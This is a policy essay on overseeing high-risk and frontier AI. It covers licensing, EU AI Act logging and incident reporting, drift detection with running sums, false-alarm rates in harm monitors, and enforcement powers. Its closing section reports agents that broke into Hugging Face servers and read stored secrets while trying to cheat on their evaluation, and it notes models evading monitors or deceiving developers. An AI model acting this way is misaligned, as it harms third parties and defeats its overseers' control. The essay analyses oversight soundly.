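A notified body can examine the planned changes to the scan reader, but Tallwood does its own assessment of ShortRank and so approves its own plan. If Tallwood wrote that it would "retrain periodically to improve results", it could claim that it had planned almost any update. An authority could object that the plan is too vague to specify any change in advance, but only after finding and reading it.

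In *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, the philosopher Ferrario (2026) asks when a changed AI system still counts as the same system. In one example, a hospital uses AI to sort emergency patients into high and low priority. A respiratory disease outbreak brings in many more older patients. The provider retrains the system overnight for about a month, adds rules to reduce unfairness by age, and changes how the software explains its decisions. The hospital's engineers also make their own changes. Accuracy stays stable, so the provider insists it is the same system, but many doctors no longer trust it and want a full reassessment.

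Ferrario would compare the system's purpose, the standards it has to meet (such as accuracy, fairness and clear explanations), and how well it meets them overall, before and after the changes. The new fairness rules and explanations change the standards, so unless the provider had planned for these changes, Ferrario would treat the updated software as a new system, even though its accuracy hardly changed.

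This is useful because it stops a provider from citing one stable number as proof that nothing important has changed. The overall score is harder to use, because someone has to decide how much fairness is worth a percentage point of accuracy, and because an improved system would also count as a new one if the test were taken literally. Ferrario offers the method as a way of thinking about audits, not as a tested procedure.

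Ferrario also points out that the Act has no test for whether two systems in use at once are the same. The triage provider has sold licences to twelve institutions. If one hospital discovers a fault after months of local changes, the authority has to work out which of the other eleven have it.

### The case for licensing frontier models

A bad update to a scan reader can be undone, but if Northlight publishes the weights of NL-5, no regulator can get the copies back. This is one of the main reasons for requiring permission before release.

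In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), Markus Anderljung and colleagues argued that dangerous abilities can appear in a model unexpectedly, that developers struggle to prevent misuse after release, and that models can spread quickly. They proposed safety standards, registration and reporting, and a regulator with enforcement powers that might include licensing.

More recent proposals specify when a developer would need permission. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, consider requiring it before a developer trains a model, releases its weights, or gives customers access to it through the developer's own computers. They compare this to nuclear power, where a company needs permission to build a reactor and again to run it. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, wants developers of the most capable systems to guarantee safety and control before development, with lighter rules for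 less powerful systems.

*A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, by the campaign group ControlAI, proposes three licences: one for training a model with more than 10²⁵ operations, one for running a data centre at more than 10¹⁷ operations a second, and one for building an application on a licensed model. These thresholds are low, so the regulator would have to process many applications from organisations far from the frontier. Dozens of models have already passed the first threshold, which is the same as the EU's, and about a hundred leading AI chips are enough to reach the second.

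### What the US government did in 2026

The federal government has come close to licensing some frontier models without a licensing law. By May 2026, the major American developers had all agreed to let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation test models before release. The center had completed more than 40 assessments, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026).

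In April, Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had unusual hacking abilities. President Trump responded on 2 June with an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which set up a classified test of such abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Their developers may give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the models with other trusted partners. The whole process is formally voluntary.

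On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the public lost access to them, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the measure as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5. Two weeks later, at the government's request, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared the model for a broad launch.

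Adam Conner's Center for American Progress article calls this de facto licensing. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reaches the same conclusion. OpenAI described what it received as a request, and Conner infers the threat behind it from what had just happened to Anthropic. His inference is reasonable, since a company that has watched the government take away a competitor's product will find it hard to refuse.

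Conner (2026) reports in *The Many Open Questions* that the administration finalised its framework for these reviews in August but had not published it by mid-October. A manufacturer of scan readers can look up what the FDA expects and how it has treated similar products. But outsiders can't check what Northlight would have to show, or whether the government treated Northlight's competitors the same way.

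### What would a model have to pass?

A drug trial has an endpoint, such as how many patients survive for five years. Frontier models have no equivalent, so a regulator might refuse or approve them without a good reason. The FDA's experience with general-purpose AI offers little help, because as of September 2026 it had authorised no device that used generative AI, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*.

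Supporters of licensing can reply that a regulator could start with one danger it knows how to test for. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argues that the classified hacking test gives the government a way to tell when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold, which a compulsory system would need. The test would help an official decide which models need close attention. But she would still not know how strong NL-5's safeguards must be before she grants permission, and the test would miss dangers unrelated to hacking.

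Another option, based on clearance, is to compare each new model with an approved one. ControlAI proposes automatic approval for applications that are substantially similar to existing ones and bring no significant gain in ability. But small gains add up. If each new model were only 5 per cent better at hacking than the last, the tenth new model would be about 63 per cent better than the original. The regulator would therefore need to compare new models with a fixed reference as well as with the latest approved one.

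Developers could also submit a *safety case*, a written argument, backed by evidence, that a particular model is safe enough for a particular use. This avoids the need for a single endpoint but leaves more to the judgement of officials, who may know less than the developer.

### Models at work before release

A rule that requires permission before a model is sold doesn't cover the model's use inside the company that made it. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 ran mostly on an unreleased model. The AI Now Institute notes that the FDA's power depends on controlling entry to the market, and that it is unclear whether a company developing AI for its own use is in the market. If it is, a supermarket chain that develops AI for its own use could count as an AI company.

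The usual answer is to require permission before training, as ControlAI proposes. Drug regulation is similar in that a company must submit its plans to the FDA, which can stop them, before it gives a new drug to the first volunteers. But by then researchers already have a drug to study in the laboratory. Before Northlight trains NL-5, there is no model to test, so officials can judge only Northlight's security, plans and record.

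A second decision after training, before Northlight's own staff could use NL-5 widely, would fill much of this gap. Officials would have a trained model to test, and it would not yet be writing the company's code or running its experiments. They would also need access to the company to check whether it had waited for the decision.

### Newcomers and favourites

Licensing costs weigh more heavily on small companies. If an application costs $5 million to prepare, that is 1 per cent of annual revenue for a developer that earns $500 million a year and 0.01 per cent for one that earns $50 billion. A large company also has the money to wait for a decision, while a start-up may run out.

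A high threshold would exempt most small companies, and a newcomer could save money by relying on a competitor's earlier approval, as device manufacturers do. Lee and colleagues' figures are somewhat reassuring, because companies that weren't publicly traded made nearly half of the AI devices. But almost all of those devices went through the cheapest route, so the figures are weak evidence about a system that would require full trials or months of testing by specialists.

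Favouritism is a separate danger. The James Madison Institute warns that an administration could make release depend on political concessions, including limits on what a model may say. The Center for American Progress describes a hypothetical administration that secretly gives one political party, but not the other, access to a new model before an election. Published criteria and written reasons would make favouritism harder to hide. The secret framework of 2026 has made this objection much stronger than it was when licensing was only a proposal.

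### Congress and the courts

A compulsory federal licence would almost certainly need an act of Congress. Mark and Scher explain that the Supreme Court requires clear authorisation before an agency decides questions of major economic or political importance, and that since 2024 courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law. Just Security expects courts to block any permit system without a plausible basis in law. A law already authorises export controls, which may help explain why the administration used them against Anthropic.

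An agency could still take a long time to issue its rules after Congress acts. Mark and Scher count up to 90 days for White House review of a draft, commonly 30 to 60 days for public comment, and up to 90 days for a final review. Together these steps can take up to 240 days, not including the time to write the rule and answer the comments. The agency would also need separate approval to send developers a standard questionnaire, and the steps Mark and Scher list for that approval add up to 268 days.

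Congress could exempt the agency from some of these steps, as Mark and Scher recommend. It could also set a broad standard and let officials apply it to one model at a time, just as the FDA reviews software that reads medical scans without writing a new regulation for each product.

The First Amendment, which protects free speech, raises a harder problem. Mark and Scher think it probably protects the algorithms that engineers write and discuss, as well as text that people produce with a model. They think it probably doesn't protect weights, which only a machine can use. The Supreme Court has not ruled on any of this. If a court did treat a model licence as a restriction on speech, the government would generally need four safeguards:

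- clear standards for granting or refusing the licence
- a prompt decision
- access to the courts
- a duty on the government to justify a refusal

The last of these conflicts with the FDA model, in which the manufacturer bears the burden of proof. If a regulator refused a licence because nobody could tell whether a model was safe, the developer might win in court. The government could answer that it was testing what the model can do, not the content of its output, since courts have been more willing to accept limits on what software does. That argument is easier to make about a model that breaks into computers than about one that explains how to make a biological weapon, because the second model's dangerous output is text.

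Even then, the government might succeed on grounds of national security. In 2010 the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training designated terrorist groups in peaceful conflict resolution, without requiring proof that the groups were about to attack the United States. Mark and Scher expect courts to find AI's help with biological weapons a more convincing reason for restrictions than the possibility of people losing control of AI.

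Conner wants Congress to consider letting the president restrict a model temporarily, provided the government discloses the decision and the developer can challenge it in court. Congress might also be able to overturn the decision. Such a law would still need a published standard and a deadline, because without them a temporary restriction could last for the model's entire commercial life.

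## Monitoring high-risk uses while they run

An approved product can get worse even if nobody changes it. For example, if a hospital replaces its scanners, an AI tool trained on images from the old ones may start to miss more tumours.

Proposals for AI oversight often rely on "real-time monitoring" to catch such problems, but people use the phrase for three different arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who sees the data | How soon | Existing example |
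|---|---|---|---|
| The firm watches its own system | The firm | Often instantly | Brokers' software that blocks oversized orders |
| The firm sends data to the regulator | The firm, then the regulator | Usually a day or more later | The US record of share and options orders |
| The regulator has a live view | Both at once | Within seconds or minutes | Readings from US nuclear reactors during an emergency |

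Regulators rarely have a live view of the systems they oversee. American nuclear plants send the regulator a limited set of readings, such as coolant and radiation levels, once the operator has declared an emergency, and the operator still runs the reactor. An official watching ShortRank live would see a stream of scores, but no single score can show discrimination, so she would learn more from a monthly total.

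### Logs and monitoring plans under the AI Act

The AI Act makes companies monitor their own systems and lets authorities ask for the data. The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their life. The logs must help people spot risks and substantial modifications, and track how the system performs. The Act specifies exactly what the logs must contain only for systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match, and who checked the result.

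Tallwood can therefore decide for itself what ShortRank records. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) describes how recruitment software often works in stages. The software extracts information from the CV, turns it into numbers, scores the match with the job and produces a shortlist. If ShortRank logged only the final score, nobody could tell whether it had undervalued an applicant's experience or failed to read the page that described it.

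Providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months unless another law sets a different period, according to the text of Article 19 on artificialintelligenceact.eu. The European Commission's *Article 26* gives deployers the same duty. Six months is short for hiring, because an applicant rejected in January might not suspect discrimination until September, when the evidence may be gone. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council gave the AI Office the power to order companies under its direct supervision to retain data, but an order can't recover logs that have already been deleted.

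Deployers must also monitor the system according to its instructions. If an employer has reason to think that using ShortRank as instructed could endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must stop using the software and tell both Tallwood and the market surveillance authority.

An authority can obtain the logs by making a reasoned request under *Article 21* (artificialintelligenceact.eu). *Article 74* (European Commission) also gives the authority full access to the provider's documentation and to the data used to train and test the system, through a remote connection where appropriate. The authority can see the source code only if it needs the code to judge compliance and other checks have not settled the matter. None of these powers gives the authority a live feed from the system.

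The European Commission's *Article 72* sets out the provider's main duty. Tallwood must follow a written monitoring plan to collect and analyse data on ShortRank's performance for as long as the product is in use. The Commission was originally going to impose a standard template for these plans. Since the July amendment, it only has to publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, three months before the duties start for hiring software. Some freedom is sensible because a scan reader and a ranking tool need different measures, but officials will find it harder to compare plans that have nothing in common.

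Tallwood will also depend on other companies for much of the data. Employers know who got an interview, and the Act requires them to pass information to the provider only "where relevant". If ShortRank runs on NL-5, Tallwood needs information from Northlight too, because an update to NL-5 could shift ShortRank's scores overnight even though Tallwood had changed nothing. Punzi and colleagues, who worked with a bank's developers and compliance staff, found that companies in Tallwood's position can struggle to get the technical details they need, including after the product is on sale.

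The software that companies use to build hiring models may not help much either. Narayanan (2025), in *Designing for Ethical AI*, tested eight popular tools and found few built-in ways to monitor bias after deployment.

### The stock market's record of every order

On 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones share index fell by almost 1,000 points and recovered most of the loss within about half an hour. Some shares briefly traded for a cent. Officials took nearly five months to publish an explanation of the "flash crash", partly because they had to piece together records from many separate markets. In 2012 the SEC ordered the exchanges to build a single record, the Consolidated Audit Trail. It tracks each order for American shares and options from when a broker receives it, through every change, until it is traded or cancelled.

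Brokers and exchanges report each day's activity by eight o'clock the next trading morning, and officials get the corrected version several days after that, so they do not have a live view. The system was also slow to build. The exchanges replaced their first contractor in 2019, and brokers began reporting only in 2020, a decade after the crash.

The planners expected about 58 billion records a day, but the system now takes in hundreds of billions. By the mid-2020s it cost roughly $200 million a year to run, several times the early estimates. Officials can now answer questions that used to require months of collecting records. For example, when the share price of the retailer GameStop soared in January 2021, SEC staff could show that the number of accounts trading the stock in a day had risen from about 10,000 to nearly 900,000.

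The original design raised privacy concerns because it included customers' names, addresses, birth dates and Social Security numbers. Critics feared that officials could search any investor's trades without suspecting a crime, or that hackers could steal the data, as they had stolen information from the SEC's own company-filing system in 2016. The SEC dropped the Social Security numbers in 2020, and in 2025 it stopped requiring names, addresses and years of birth. Officials can still use a code to follow one customer's trades, and can ask the broker for the name if they need it. In November 2025 the SEC extended its review of a plan to collect less data, according to PolicyRisk's *SEC Extends Review* (2025).

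The arguments over funding have lasted as long. A federal appeals court threw out the SEC's funding arrangement in July 2025, and the exchanges then proposed another. On 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed to take over the whole system from the 29 exchanges and associations responsible for it. Congress would pay for it instead of the industry (Legis1, *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data*, 2026). The public can comment on the proposal until 25 January 2027.

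The proposal would also require firms to keep most of the clocks they use to time orders within 50 milliseconds of federal standards and to check them during the day. Anyone combining logs from several AI companies would need a similar rule. If one company's agent passes a task to another's and the companies' clocks differ by two seconds, the logs may show the second agent starting the task before the first one sent it.

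### Limits and halts that act at once

A record that arrives the next morning is too late to stop a crash, so brokers and exchanges have to use automatic controls. Since 2011, brokers have had to check orders against size and credit limits before the orders reach an exchange. Exchanges stop all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7 per cent in a day, and again if the fall reaches 13 per cent. If it reaches 20 per cent, they close until the next day. Separate rules pause trading in a single share for at least five minutes if its price moves too far too fast.

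Some evidence suggests that pausing trading helps. During the flash crash, a futures exchange automatically stopped trading in one important contract for five seconds, and prices began to recover soon afterwards. But on 24 August 2015, exchanges automatically paused trading nearly 1,300 times in 471 shares and funds, which made it harder for traders to work out what the funds were worth.

An AI developer could give its agents similar limits. Northlight could cap how much money an agent may spend, or how many outside computers it may contact, before a person has to approve more. Its software would enforce the cap immediately, and an oversight body could set the minimum standard and study the logs later. This division of work is best suited to harms that happen fast. ShortRank doesn't need a five-second pause, because discrimination in hiring usually becomes visible only over weeks or months.

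### Sentinel: the question travels, the data stay put

The FDA monitors medicines through Sentinel, a system that can draw on the records of more than 100 million people without gathering them in one place. Congress told the agency to build the system in 2007, three years after Vioxx's manufacturer withdrew the painkiller because it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. A pilot began in 2009, and the full system followed in 2016.

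Insurers and health organisations keep their own data but arrange it in a common format. When the FDA has a question, such as whether a new blood thinner causes more bleeding than an older one, a coordinating centre writes a program and sends it to these organisations. Each one runs it on its own computers and returns mainly totals, which the centre combines.

After many reports of bleeding in patients taking the blood thinner dabigatran, early results from the pilot in 2012 suggested that it caused no more serious bleeding than warfarin, the older treatment. Two years later, a larger FDA study of older patients adjusted for more of the differences between patients on the two drugs. It found less bleeding in the brain with dabigatran but more in the stomach and gut. A quick comparison of totals can therefore be too reassuring. The records are also often months old by the time anyone queries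 them.

ShortRank would suit this method. Suppose ten employers each receive applications from 100 women and 100 men, and ShortRank shortlists 30 of the women and 36 of the men at each. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large more than a third of the time at a single employer, but less than once in 200 times in the combined totals for all ten. The combined totals would give the regulator good reason to investigate without any CV leaving an employer's computers.

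The AI Act doesn't set up a network like this, but Tallwood could create a small one through its contracts with customers. Those employers would first have to agree on what counts as being shortlisted. Common definitions were easier to establish in medicine because insurers already used common billing codes. But those codes rarely show which software helped to read a scan, so even Sentinel could not easily monitor the scan reader.

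### Detecting drift with a running sum

Once the data are available, someone has to decide whether a change is real. Error rates go up and down every week by chance. A common method, known as a CUSUM chart, adds up small excesses until they become hard to explain as luck:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + x_t − target − slack)

Here x_t is this week's error rate, S_(t−1) is last week's sum and S_t is the new sum. The target is the approved version's error rate. The slack is a small allowance for chance, and the "max" keeps good weeks from hiding a later problem. The monitor raises an alarm when the sum passes a limit chosen in advance.

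Suppose the approved scan reader missed 10 per cent of tumours, and radiologists now confirm 500 tumours a week across all the hospitals that use it. With a slack of 1 percentage point, only the part of the weekly miss rate above 11 per cent adds to the sum. The alarm limit is 5.

| Week | Tumours missed | Compared with 11% | Running sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4% | −0.6 | 0 |
| 2 | 11.6% | +0.6 | 0.6 |
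| 3 | 9.8% | −1.2 | 0 |
| 4 | 12.6% | +1.6 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 12.2% | +1.2 | 2.8 |
| 6 | 13.4% | +2.4 | 5.2 (alarm) |

Week 4 alone would be weak evidence that the device had changed, since an unchanged device would do at least that badly about one week in thirty. Three such weeks in a row are much less likely to happen by chance.

A lower alarm limit detects problems sooner but causes more false alarms. With a limit of 5, a device that suddenly starts missing 13 per cent of tumours sets off the alarm after about three weeks on average, and an unchanged device causes a false alarm roughly once in 20 years. Halving the limit detects the change about a week sooner but causes a false alarm about every 15 months. That might be worthwhile for one manufacturer, but an oversight body that followed 1,000 products would go from about one false alarm a week to about fifteen.

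The sum also depends on knowing which results were wrong. A radiologist who reads the same scan can catch many of the software's misses immediately, but a tumour that both miss may not be found for a year. ShortRank's results often can't be checked against a right answer, because nobody finds out how well the rejected applicants would have done the job. Tallwood could instead track the ratio of women's selection rate to men's, and start adding to the sum when the ratio falls below the approved level. However, the chart would stay flat if the approved version was already biased, so this method would not detect that bias.

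A chart can also miss a fault that nobody thought to measure. In Ferrario's triage example, an accuracy chart would have stayed flat. Only a review of patients' records showed that the system's explanations had become useless for talking to families.

### A hundred thousand alarms a day

A running sum tests for a change in the average. Developers may also want to catch individual harmful acts, which is much harder when those acts are rare.

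Suppose agents built on NL-5 make 10 million decisions a day, of which 100 are harmful. Northlight's monitor catches 90 per cent of the harmful decisions and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the harmless ones.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 99,999 | 100,089 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,899,901 | 9,899,911 |
| Total | 100 | 9,999,900 | 10,000,000 |

Fewer than one alarm in a thousand is genuine. If a person spent five minutes on each, Northlight would need more than 1,000 reviewers working eight hours a day, and ten harmful decisions would still get through.

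Reducing false alarms would help far more than catching every harmful decision, which would add only ten genuine alarms. If the monitor wrongly flagged 0.01 per cent of harmless decisions, it would raise about 1,000 false alarms, and one alarm in twelve would be genuine. Northlight could get close to this rate by running a second check on everything the first one flags. But if both checks use similar models, they may make the same mistakes, and the second will then remove fewer false alarms than expected.

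Northlight could avoid the reviews by blocking every flagged decision automatically. However, if the errors fell at random, a customer whose agent makes 100 harmless decisions a day would have about a 63 per cent chance of at least one wrongful block each day. Automatic blocking makes more sense for a few actions that are hard to undo, such as deleting a company's files or sending a large payment.

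Frontier models have also become harder to monitor, in part because they can do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

### Who reads the alarms

An alarm is useful only if it reaches someone who can act on it. On 1 August 2012, before the market opened, computers at the American broker Knight Capital sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error caused by incorrectly installed trading software. Nobody had set these emails up as alerts, and staff didn't usually read them. In the first 45 minutes of trading, Knight's system sent millions of unintended orders, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The SEC later fined it $12 million for inadequate controls.

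The AI Act requires deployers to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* warns that companies tend to offer an organisation chart as proof. Better evidence would be a named reviewer, a stated point at which they must step in, someone they report to, and a record of what they did. Many medium-sized firms also can't show that their data retention rules cover the AI systems they use, or that anyone knows how to retrieve the logs.

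Even a named reviewer may stop paying attention after a thousand false alarms. Airports project fake images of weapons onto X-ray screens to keep staff alert and measure how many they spot. Northlight could similarly add known harmful cases to its reviewers' queue.

Sending every alarm to the regulator would only shift the backlog from the company to the regulator. American banks and other financial firms file more than four million reports of suspicious activity a year, many partly to protect themselves, and investigators read only a small share. An oversight body would probably do better to collect totals and confirmed cases, then re-examine a random sample of the alarms that the company dismissed. Repeat measurements kept Gujarat's pollution auditors honest in much the same way.

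### Watching the system means watching people

The logs used to detect a faulty system also contain people's CVs, medical scans and private conversations. Keeping these logs longer helps a job applicant prove discrimination, but it also leaves more personal data for hackers to steal and employers to search.

Checking for ethnic bias requires data on applicants' ethnicity, which is especially sensitive. The July 2026 amendment lets providers of high-risk systems use such data to detect and correct bias if other data, such as artificial or anonymised records, would not be adequate. Providers must restrict access to the data, may not pass it on, and must delete it once they have corrected the bias. The amendment also lets deployers use such data under similar conditions, but does not require them to check for bias.

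The history of the audit trail suggests that a regulator should settle these questions before building a database. The trail's planners designed a central store of personal details, and the SEC spent years removing those details. An AI log could identify each applicant by a code from the beginning, and the employer could hold the key. An oversight body that needs only totals could follow Sentinel's example and never receive the logs, though it would have to suppress very small numbers. If a company rejected the only disabled applicant for a job, a total of one would identify that person.

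### Models on a user's own machine

Monitoring is much harder when a model runs on its user's own computer. If Northlight published NL-5's weights, people could run copies without sending Northlight any data. The provider's duty to keep logs covers only logs under its control, so Northlight would have none to keep for those copies.

The Act also leaves much of this use unregulated. According to Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), it places no deployer duties on individuals who use AI for purely personal purposes. It also exempts systems released under free and open-source licences, unless they are high-risk, fall under a ban or have transparency duties. Neither exemption applies to a recruiter who ranks CVs with a downloaded model at work. Her employer would have to keep logs and monitor the system, but an authority would probably learn of this use only from a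 complaint or an inspection.

Developers could build a reporting function into the model's software, but a skilled user could remove it. The function would also send honest users' private work to a company or a government, which few people would accept on every laptop.

An oversight body can still watch the points where a model's output affects other people. It could compare women's share of a large employer's applicants with their share of those interviewed, whether the employer screens applicants with ShortRank, with a downloaded model or without AI. Banks can look for unusual payments, and website operators for automated attacks, without knowing which model is behind them. These checks wouldn't catch someone who privately asks a downloaded model how to make a weapon, because the answer doesn't affect anyone else until that person acts on it.

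## Incident reports, inspections and penalties

Companies usually learn that an AI system has harmed someone before officials do, so oversight laws require them to report the worst cases. The EU, New York and California set different deadlines and require reports of different events.

| | EU, high-risk systems | New York | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | The provider | The frontier developer | The frontier developer |
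| To whom | The market surveillance authority where the incident happened, or the AI Office for systems it supervises | The AI office in the Department of Financial Services | The Office of Emergency Services |
| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Shorter deadlines | 10 days for a death; 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police, if people face imminent death or serious injury | As in New York |
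| Start date | December 2027 for hiring software | January 2027 | January 2026 |

Under the EU Act, an event is a *serious incident* if it directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights. Discrimination by ShortRank could be such a breach.

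New York and California require reports only about frontier models, and they define a *critical safety incident* in almost the same words. The New York State Senate's text lists four events:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and a person is injured or dies as a result
- a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage from one incident, becomes real and causes harm
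- the developer loses control of a model, and a person is injured or dies
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

Most of this definition requires physical injury or damage on a huge scale, so an incident in which a frontier model emptied a few thousand bank accounts might not qualify.

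### From the first report to the first order

Under the European Commission's *Article 73*, the 15 days can start when the deployer becomes aware of an incident. If an employer in Vienna discovers that ShortRank marks women down, Tallwood may have fewer than 15 days left by the time it hears. It might have only two days if applicants are harmed in both Austria and Poland, where it also sells ShortRank, because Tallwood is based in Germany and the harm could count as a widespread infringement. Tallwood can send an incomplete report first and complete it later. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* explains that the draft guidance uses the deployer's business location if nobody knows where the incident happened.

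It is harder to say when a provider became "aware" of discrimination than of a death, because the provider could keep collecting data on a gap between men's and women's scores before calling it an incident. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes the reports as an early warning system, but they won't provide early warning if providers wait until they are certain.

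After reporting, Tallwood must investigate and correct the fault. It must tell the authorities before changing ShortRank in any way that could affect later checks on the cause. A company that updates its software every week should therefore keep a copy of the faulty version. The authority has seven days to take appropriate measures. It must also tell the Commission and, in a discrimination case, the public bodies that protect fundamental rights.

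The scan reader's manufacturer instead reports missed tumours under medical device law. The only further reports the AI Act requires from it are of breaches of fundamental rights, for example if the device works much worse for one ethnic group.

### Two million device reports a year

The FDA has collected reports about medical devices for decades and now receives more than two million a year. Manufacturers normally have 30 days to report a death, a serious injury, or a malfunction that would likely cause either if it happened again.

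Even so, many problems never reach the agency. In 1986 Congress's auditors estimated that the FDA heard about fewer than 1 per cent of the device problems in hospitals. Congress responded in 1990 by requiring hospitals to report deaths and serious injuries. Manufacturers' reports are often late, too. In a 2025 *BMJ* article, Everhart and colleagues examined 4.4 million manufacturer reports from late 2019 to 2022. Manufacturers had sent 71 per cent within the 30-day deadline and about 9 per cent after more than six months. Most of the rest had missing or invalid dates.

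The FDA made matters worse by letting some manufacturers file summaries that the public could not see. By the time it ended this practice in 2019, the summaries covered about 5.7 million incidents.

The person filing a report about an AI device also often can't tell whether the software was at fault. Handley and colleagues reviewed 429 reports in 2024. They judged that AI might have contributed to the problem in 108 (25 per cent) and could not tell in another 148 (34 per cent). If a radiologist and the scan-reading software both miss a tumour, the patient's notes may record only that the cancer was found late, so nobody has a reason to file a report about the device.

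The FDA's count therefore can't show how often a device fails. A product with 200 reports may be dangerous, or it may be used in more hospitals, by staff who report problems more conscientiously. Individual reports can still reveal faults that nobody had thought to measure. Reports about AI systems would be easier to interpret if the form required the software version, the relevant log entries and whether a person had overruled the system.

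### An investigation by the AI Office

A case about a hiring tool that Northlight had built on NL-5 would go to the AI Office. A rejected applicant could start the case with a complaint, or the Polish authority could start it with a request, which the AI Office would have to answer within four months. Most of the rules the tool might break don't apply until December 2027, but Articles 75a to 75c already give the AI Office its powers.

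Officials can begin with a simple request for information. Northlight may decline to reply, but a misleading answer can cost it up to €7.5 million or 1 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. If the AI Office makes the request by formal decision, Northlight has to answer. Officials can also order Northlight to give them access to the tool and explain how it works, and can appoint outside experts to help.

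During an inspection, inspectors can enter offices, copy records, question staff and seal rooms, with police help if Northlight obstructs them. Some countries require a judge's permission. The judge can check that the search is not arbitrary or excessive, but can't decide whether it is necessary. Inspectors can enter only premises in the EU, so if a company's engineers and computers are in San Francisco, they would have to examine it mostly from a distance.

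Northlight could end the case early by offering commitments, such as a monthly comparison of women's and men's selection rates. If the AI Office accepts them, the commitments become binding and the office closes the case without deciding whether Northlight broke the law. This saves time, but gives other companies less guidance on what the law requires. The AI Office can reopen the case if Northlight breaks its commitments or turns out to have supplied false information.

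Otherwise, the AI Office sends Northlight its preliminary findings, considers the reply, and can then order the company to comply by a set date. The usual maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, although for smaller firms it is whichever is lower. The AI Office must publish its decision and name the company.

It can also impose daily payments of up to 5 per cent of average daily income or turnover until the company complies. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion a year, the calculation is

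€10 billion ÷ 365 × 0.05 ≈ €1.37 million a day.

The AI Office can impose these payments to enforce its final order, or earlier in the case when a company refuses an inspection or withholds information. A company that delayed for 100 days could owe €137 million in addition to any fine.

### Separate powers over general-purpose models

The Commission has different powers over the models themselves. Model providers' duties started in August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate breaches or impose fines until 2 August 2026, as Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* explains.

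| | AI systems under the AI Office | General-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| Access | The system and explanations of it | The model, including weights, source code and the computers that host it |
| Entry to premises | Yes, in the EU | No |
| Usual maximum fine | 3 per cent of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The same |
| Daily payments | Up to 5 per cent of average daily income or turnover | None |

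Under the European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), the Commission can demand at least as much access to a model as the provider's own employees have. It can also make the provider switch off any logging that would show what the evaluators are testing, which makes it harder for the provider to prepare the model for the tests. Outside experts must be independent, and the Commission checks whether they have had contracts with any provider in the past year.

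A provider gets at least 21 days to reply to preliminary findings before the Commission can fine it. But in an urgent case, if the Commission makes a preliminary finding of a breach and sees a risk of serious harm, it can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings.

If the Commission's scientific panel sends a "qualified alert" about a dangerous model, the AI Office has two weeks to decide whether to act, according to Stieffatre's *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office*.

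### The break-ins of 2026

These powers took effect just after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The agents were trying to cheat on their own evaluation, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's own systems.

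OpenAI first disclosed its agents' break-in at Hugging Face in July. By the end of the month it had found that the agents had affected more organisations than it first reported, according to ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026). On 26 August OpenAI and two independent research firms published technical reports, though OpenAI left out some details, according to Forlini's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Anthropic disclosed that its Claude model had attacked three organisations during tests, and Meta reported a similar case.

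OpenAI admitted in its report that an internal team had seen models reach the open internet in late May, and that an alert in June had not stopped the evaluation (The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*). A report to a regulator in May might have prevented the break-in, but the incident-reporting laws would probably not have required one, because nothing serious had happened yet. The FDA's rule on malfunctions covers this kind of near miss. In New York and California, a near miss counts as an incident only if the model deceived its developer in the way the law describes.

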